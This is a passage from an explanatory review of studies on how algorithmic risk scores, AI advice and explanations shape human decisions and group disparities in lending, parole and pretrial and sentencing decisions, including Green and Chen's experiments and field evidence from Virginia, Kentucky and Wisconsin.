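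The two papers share two authors and vary the same two things, so they may describe the same experiment and should not count as independent confirmation. Still, they suggest why short explanations sometimes fail. Participants in the Prosper experiment saw only six facts about each applicant, all of which the model had already used, so they had little other information to weigh against the model's reasons.

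*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses observational data from a Chinese lender to show how much working loan officers can add when they do have such information, and what gets in the way. It covers small-business loans that officers approved in 2024, after reading an AI report and interviewing each applicant for about half an hour. The AI had recommended rejecting 61 percent of these loans.

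On average, the officers reduced profits by about 0.5 percent of the amount lent, but they improved on the AI's recommendation in 52 percent of cases. They added more value when they used information that is hard to put in a database, such as whether the applicant's family would help with repayments. They added less when they had personal connections to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet a weekly target. Chen and colleagues did not test explanations, and their data leave out rejected applicants. But their results suggest that better explanations will not help much if an officer has other reasons to approve or reject a loan.

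### AI advice for loan officers in Egypt

The model was biased in the experiments with Prosper loans and the $10,000 loans, but in an Egyptian trial the bias came from the loan officers. For *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, Jung (2025) recruited 720 loan officers from 29 microfinance institutions and showed them past applications with randomly assigned male or female names. Officers earned bonuses for approving loans that had been repaid and rejecting those that had not, and paid penalties for mistakes.

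Loan officers approved the same application 6.2 percent more often when it had a man's name. Nearly all of the difference came from weak applications. Among loans that later defaulted, officers approved applications with a man's name 14.7 percent more often, compared with 1.2 percent among loans that borrowers repaid. Jung concludes that the officers were generous to weak male applicants rather than harsh to strong female ones. Raising the bonuses and penalties led officers to spend longer on each decision and eliminated the gap. Telling them their score on a test of unconscious bias did not appear to help.

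In a second round, Jung tested a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot recommended approving or rejecting each application and gave two justifications. One group of officers had no AI, a second could only read the advice, and a third could also ask the chatbot questions. According to the trial's registration, *Addressing Gender Bias in Small Business Lending* (Jung, 2025), each officer was to judge ten new applications, and the researchers aimed for about 250 officers per group.

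AI advice improved loan officers' decisions whether they could only read it or could also ask questions, and being able to ask questions brought no further benefit. It may instead have let the officers' own bias affect their decisions again. When the chatbot wrongly recommended approving a loan that had defaulted, officers who could question it were more likely to follow the advice if the applicant had a man's name. They asked more questions about applications with women's names. When the chatbot was right, the applicant's name made no difference. Jung found no such pattern among officers who could only read the advice.

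The trial shows that people can use the same advice differently for different groups. The chatbot's recommendations did not depend on the applicant's gender, so the inequality came from how hard officers questioned those recommendations. Equalising the quality of explanations would not have prevented this. The trial did not test justifications separately, because every officer who received advice also received them.

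The extra questions helped officers catch more of the chatbot's mistakes on women's applications, so fewer women would have received loans they could not repay. This would have benefited the bank, but an auditor comparing approval rates would see men doing better, even though officers' decisions on bad loans were more accurate for women.

### Housing and job titles

Experiments outside lending give similarly mixed results. *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023) studied bidding in a rental housing market, where participants had help from models that were biased to different degrees. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, explanations led participants to make less fair decisions, even after they no longer had the model's predictions or explanations. People may therefore learn a model's bias from its explanations and keep it. *On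 Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2022) asked people to judge AI predictions of someone's occupation. Explanations that highlighted gender made the model seem less fair, and people who thought it less fair overrode it more often. But the explanations didn't help them tell good predictions from bad ones, and some of their overrides made the outcome less fair.

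### Why the experiments disagree

Much depends on whether the model or the person is more biased. As a rough approximation, the final gap between two groups is

final gap = reliance × model's gap + (1 − reliance) × person's own gap

where reliance runs from 0, for someone who ignores the model, to 1, for someone who always follows it. Suppose explanations raise reliance from 0.5 to 0.7. If the model's gap is 20 points and the person's own gap is 5, the final gap widens from 12.5 to 15.5 points. If the model has no gap and the person's own is 10, the final gap narrows from 5 to 3 points.

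The first case resembles the Prosper experiment, where explanations led people to follow more closely a model that was more biased than they were. The second resembles what a lender might hope for in Egypt, where the officers were more biased than the chatbot. But the formula assumes that people rely on the model equally in every case. Officers who could question the chatbot followed its mistakes more often for men, so a neutral model did not guarantee neutral decisions. The evaluators Wang, Zhang and Lu studied also departed from the formula, but more usefully, because they disagreed with the algorithm mainly when it was inconsistent.

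Whether people can see the bias also matters, but seeing it doesn't always lead them to correct it. Explanations that listed race and gender led to more overrides in Chan's experiment, but explanations that listed sex led to fewer approvals of women in the Prosper experiment. One possible reason is that Chan's participants compared two borrowers side by side, so they could see whom the penalty harmed and remove the harm by approving both. The Prosper participants judged one applicant at a time. A woman's sex was one of six inputs on the chart, and the other five could seem to justify rejecting her on their own.

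Bonuses for repayment can be expected to reduce bias that costs the lender money but protect bias that seems profitable. This would explain why they removed the officers' bias in Egypt but made Chan's participants avoid explanations. The Egyptian officers lost money by approving weak applications from men, so higher stakes gave them a reason to stop. In Chan's experiment, the model rated the non-white or female borrower as the worse risk, so anyone who trusted it expected to lose money by treating the borrowers equally. To counter bias that seems profitable, a lender would need to require officers to read the explanation, or have the decision reviewed by someone whose pay does not depend on the loan.

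None of these experiments varied the quality of explanations by group. The Prosper charts used the model's real weights for everyone, and the Egyptian officers got the same kind of justification whatever the applicant's name. Chan came closest, by showing some people explanations that included race and gender and others explanations that omitted them. If the model used both, the finances-only version omitted real reasons, and the 7.4-point difference measures the effect that omitting them can have. But the choice of version did not depend on the borrower's group, so the experiment could not show whether uneven explanations lead to uneven decisions.

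Researchers could test this directly by giving loan officers past applications with random names, as Jung did, and separately randomising whether each explanation is faithful. In the invented lending example, officers catch half of the model's errors with a faithful explanation and a fifth without one. If the decisions were independent, about 40 wrong predictions in each group would usually be enough to detect that difference. Detecting a difference between 50 and 45 percent would take nearly 1,600 in each group.

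## How risk scores and explanations change decisions about defendants

Kentucky has used risk scores in pretrial decisions since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, so economists have long been able to study how scores change judges' decisions. They know much less about explanations, because most field studies of judges concern scores alone. The evidence on explanations comes from studies in which laypeople judged defendants on a screen.

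### The same score for Black and white defendants

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested whether people respond to a score in the same way whatever the defendant's race. They recruited 554 people online and paid them partly for accuracy. Each participant read about 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each one, once out of jail, would miss court or be arrested before trial. Everyone saw the defendant's race, sex, age, charge and record. About half also saw a score from a machine-learning model that did not use race or sex. The defendants came from the same pool of 500 in both cases, so the researchers could calculate how far the score pulled people's estimates towards it:

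influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) / (score − average estimate without it)

Suppose people who don't see the score estimate a defendant's risk at 30 percent, the score is 50 percent, and people who see it estimate 44 percent on average. The estimate has then moved 14 of the 20 percentage points toward the score, so the influence is 14/20, or 0.7.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
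|---|---|---|
| Influence of scores lower than people's own estimates | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Influence of scores higher than people's own estimates | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Share of estimates above the score | 30% | 22% |
| Share of estimates below the score | 29% | 37% |

High scores had 25.9 percent more influence when the defendant was Black. They raised estimates by 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 for white defendants, a small absolute difference of 1.3 points. The difference is statistically significant if each estimate counts separately, but not if the researchers first average the estimates for each defendant.

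Some of the racial disparity came from participants counting prior convictions twice. The model already took these convictions into account, but participants followed a high score more closely when the defendant had a long record, and were also more likely to estimate a risk above the score. Black defendants had more prior convictions on average, so this raised the estimates for them more. Race also affected how closely participants followed a high score, even after the researchers allowed for the defendant's record.

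The score still made participants more accurate. Among defendants who caused no trouble before trial, participants wrongly predicted trouble for 17.7 percent without the score and 14.8 percent with it. The improvement was about the same for both races. But the score alone was wrong about only 10.1 percent of these defendants, so participants made some of their errors by rejecting correct predictions. They could not tell how accurate the score was, and the more confident they were in their own answers, the worse they did.

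### Adding an explanation

If people double-count convictions because they don't realise that the score includes them, an explanation that lists convictions should help. Later the same year, Green and Chen tested this in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* with 1,156 people who judged defendants and 732 who judged loans from Lending Club. Each person estimated the risk in 40 cases. Some saw no score, some saw only the score, and others saw the score in one of four other formats. One of these added an explanation listing the inputs that had notably raised or lowered the prediction.

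People who saw only the score closed 46 percent of the accuracy gap between unaided people and the score in the pretrial task, and 68 percent in the loan task. Adding explanations did not significantly change accuracy in either task. Asking people for their own estimate before showing them the score raised the share of the gap they closed to 60 and 82 percent. Telling people the true outcome after each case lowered it to 1 and 33 percent, because many participants began to answer 0 or 100 percent, as if they had to say yes or no.

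In the pretrial task, high scores influenced estimates about Black defendants more than estimates about white defendants in every version. With the score alone, the influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a gap of 0.38. The gap shrank to 0.07 when people first made their own estimate. With explanations, the gap was not statistically significant, but only 174 people saw them, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a gap. Even with the inputs listed, these people tended to estimate above the score for Black defendants and below it for white defendants, and this difference was statistically significant.

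The loan records did not include race or sex, so the loan task cannot show whether explanations affect groups differently. In that task, people who saw explanations relied more on the model when its predictions were better, as a lender would want. But this happened in only one of ten combinations of task and version, and ten tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 6 percent of the time. In the pretrial task, people who saw explanations relied less on the model when its predictions were better.

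These results are evidence against the first half of Dai and colleagues' mechanism, in which good explanations help people catch a model's errors. If accurate explanations don't help people catch errors for any defendant, a group loses little by getting less accurate ones. Inaccurate explanations could still do harm by misleading people, which this experiment did not test.

### Four ways to explain the same prediction

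Explanations may help people recognise an unfair model even if they don't make anyone more accurate. To test this, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, trained a logistic regression on the Broward County records, with race as an input. They trained a second version on records they had adjusted to reduce racial bias, then explained the predictions in four styles. The defects in the records matter less here because the researchers were studying how people react to a model, not crime.

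| Style | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Influence | How much each input counts in the model, in plus and minus signs |
| Demographic | For each characteristic, the share of people in the training data who had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Which changes to this defendant's details would reverse the prediction |
| Case-based | How often people with the same details had the predicted outcome, or the most similar case |

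The first two styles describe the model or its data in general, and the last two concern the individual defendant. Each of the 160 participants saw one version of the model and one style, and rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. In two of the six cases, the original model would have made the opposite prediction if the defendant's race had been different.

Participants rated the original model as less fair than the adjusted one, and predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others. The two styles that explained individual predictions made the difference between predictions easier to see. Sensitivity explanations did this best because they showed explicitly that a different race would have changed the result. But they lowered ratings only among people who already thought it was wrong to use race. A third of the participants found using race acceptable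 or were neutral, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one.

Case-based explanations made predictions seem slightly less fair in general, though this result was only marginally significant. They may have drawn attention to how uncertain the predictions were. For defendants whose predictions depended on race, the original model's confidence averaged only 52 percent, and a participant who learned that barely half of similar people had reoffended might reasonably object to the prediction.

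An influence explanation can describe a model exactly, and so pass an audit for fidelity, without helping people see which defendants the model treats differently because of race. Two groups given equally faithful explanations in different styles could have very different chances of discovering unfair treatment.

People's fairness ratings also depend on why they think a gap between groups exists. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about imaginary cancer-prediction models. When models trained separately on two racial groups differed in accuracy, participants often thought a joint model should preserve the difference. They were less accepting of it if they blamed unbalanced data. Fairness ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what a model does. They also may not match people's decisions, since the lending experiments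 found that people can notice a model's bias and follow it anyway.

### A warning about bias

Daish and colleagues measured decisions as well as opinions. Their 48 participants, all laypeople in the US, decided whether to grant people parole. The researchers had separated those people's race and sex from their criminal records. Each participant made decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in varying order. The chart showed the size and direction of the bias and how much each input contributed to it. The recommendations favoured no group and were right exactly half the time.

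The bias figures were random, half high and half low, so the experiment tested the effect of a warning rather than of a faithful explanation.

Daish and colleagues measured bias as the absolute difference between the percentages of Black and white candidates, or of men and women, to whom a participant denied parole. They found that this difference was significantly smaller when participants used the chart than when they decided unaided. They describe the chart's further improvement over plain recommendations as marginal in the abstract but significant in the conclusion. The table compares the average differences, in percentage points, with those expected if participants had tossed a coin for every candidate.

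| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| With recommendations and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

Participants made fewer decisions without assistance, and chance produces larger gaps in small samples. If someone without any prejudice tosses a coin to decide on four Black and four white candidates, the rates for the two groups will differ by an average of 27 percentage points. With 16 candidates from each group, the average falls to 14 points. The measured gaps by race almost exactly match these figures, so the number of decisions could account for the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort the results. Participants did not decide at random, but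 the match is too close to treat the experiment as good evidence that the chart reduced bias. Comparing equal numbers of decisions from each condition would be a fairer test.

The accuracy results are also hard to interpret. Participants were right about 60 percent of candidates in every condition, while the share of their denials that were correct rose from 45 percent when they decided alone to 63 percent when they had the chart. Half of the candidates reoffended, and anyone who is right about more than half of such a group must also be right in more than half of their denials. The 45 percent average therefore does not fit well with the overall accuracy.

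The chart did not make people significantly less likely to follow the AI, and they found the system harder to use with it. They identified the amount of bias correctly 65 percent of the time and its direction 60 percent of the time. A real court would need a simpler display based on real measurements.

### Judges in Virginia, Kentucky and Wisconsin

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for non-violent felonies and sex offences. The guidelines recommended that non-violent offenders with low scores avoid jail and prison, but judges could decide otherwise. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just above and below the cutoff, who had almost the same risk but different recommendations. Those who just qualified for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences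 were about 23 percent shorter. Judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of the people who qualified.

Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders covered by the policy with those who were not, before and after the change. Among non-violent offenders, judges were more lenient toward those with low scores and harsher toward those with high scores. These effects cancelled out, so the overall incarceration rate stayed the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

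The scores did not measurably change the racial gap in sentences across the state, although the estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. The gap widened in the courts where the scores had the most influence, both because Black defendants had higher scores on average and because judges were more likely to be lenient with a white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same high score. The second cause resembles what Green and Chen saw in laypeople.

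Judges had a reason for some of their departures from the score. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. After the change, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young.

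From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in all pretrial release decisions. Green and Chen summarise a study by Megan Stevenson, which found that the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90 percent of defendants. The share who were released this way rose only slightly, to 35 percent, and then gradually fell back. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities, whereas the economist Alex Albright found in a 2019 paper that judges' use of the tool increased them. Judges in different parts of the state responded differently, so the measured effect on disparities may depend on whether a study compares defendants within a region or across the whole state.

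*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of the score from the effect of the recommendation that came with it. Judges in Kentucky received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a mistake does less harm to the judge when there is a recommendation to point to if the defendant goes on to offend. A judge who follows the tool for this reason doesn't need to understand it, so a better explanation might not change the judge's decisions.

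Virginia may be a parallel case. Its risk tool for sex offences could only authorise longer sentences, yet average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient.

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in some cases but not in others. Across about 1,900 cases, the PSA had little overall effect on release decisions or on racial differences in them. Weaker evidence suggested that it widened a gap between the sexes by making the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men. In 2025 the researchers reported that the PSA had not made decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate. The random design makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it comes from a single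 county.

### Judging the model or the decision

Green and Chen argue that researchers should evaluate the decision a person reaches with a model's help, not just the model. They propose three tests. People should be more accurate with the model than without it, rely on it more when it is more reliable, and use it the same way for every group. A score could be equally accurate for Black and white defendants and still widen the gap in detention if judges take high scores more seriously for one group. Switching from the worst way of showing the score to the best also affected people's accuracy as much as changing the model's own accuracy by 3 to 4 percent.

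By the same reasoning, Dai and colleagues' measurements of explanation quality could identify a risk, but only a study of decisions could show that anyone was worse off.

Defenders of risk scores can reasonably reply that testing a model together with its user mixes the faults of the two. If detention rates differ unfairly by 10 points, the final decisions don't show whether the score, the explanation or the judge is responsible. A court might then drop an accurate score because judges override it badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. In Green and Chen's first experiment, the participants who followed the score completely did best. If this is typical, limiting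 overrides would help more than improving explanations.

The strength of that reply depends on the purpose of the decision. Angelova and colleagues studied a bail system in which the law told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so an override that predicts misconduct badly is an error. Virginia's judges were sentencing people, and leniency towards a 19-year-old can be right even if the person is likely to reoffend. The Dane County result also counts against the reply, because the judge there was more accurate than the score. Courts need separate tests of the model and its explanations to find out what to fix, and a test of the decisions judges make with the tool to find out whether the fix helped. That last test has to be done in each court, because judges in neighbouring courts may use the same tool differently.

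### What judges saw

None of these field studies compared judges who received an explanation with judges who did not, and none involved a post hoc explanation of a black box. The pretrial tools hardly needed one, because a judge could trace their scores by hand, though the studies do not show whether judges did so. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the version of Kentucky's tool used from 2011 to 2013 added a fixed number of points for each "yes" answer to a list of questions. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The PSA works in much the same way.

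COMPAS is the exception, because its owner kept the weights secret from both judges and defendants like Eric Loomis. Green and Chen cite an analysis which found that judges in Broward County penalised Black defendants more than white ones when their scores crossed into a higher risk category. That analysis also looked only at scores, so it does not show whether an explanation would have helped.

Experiments with laypeople are the main source of evidence on how explanations affect decisions about defendants. They are better at revealing possible problems than at measuring them. In Green and Chen's experiments, participants gave the same score different weight depending on the defendant's race. Judges in parts of Virginia and in Broward County seem to have done so too, so the problem is not limited to people recruited online.

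The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over. In Green and Chen's first experiment, participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment, while Kentucky's judges disregarded most recommendations for release. Judges have more experience than the participants, see the defendant in person and may face public anger if someone they release commits a crime. Green and Chen also cite a survey in which fewer than 10 percent of judges believed that a statistical assessment could predict risk better than they could.

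The Virginia results allow a rough estimate of how much unfaithful explanations might matter in court. At the cutoff, the recommendation changed whether about 6 people in 100 were locked up. Suppose a court added explanations to the scores, and the explanations were unfaithful for 15 more people per 100 in one group than in the other, as in the invented lending example. If every unfaithful explanation led the judge to disregard the recommendation, about 0.9 more decisions per 100 would change in that group than in the other. The effect could be larger if explanations led judges to follow scores they now ignore.
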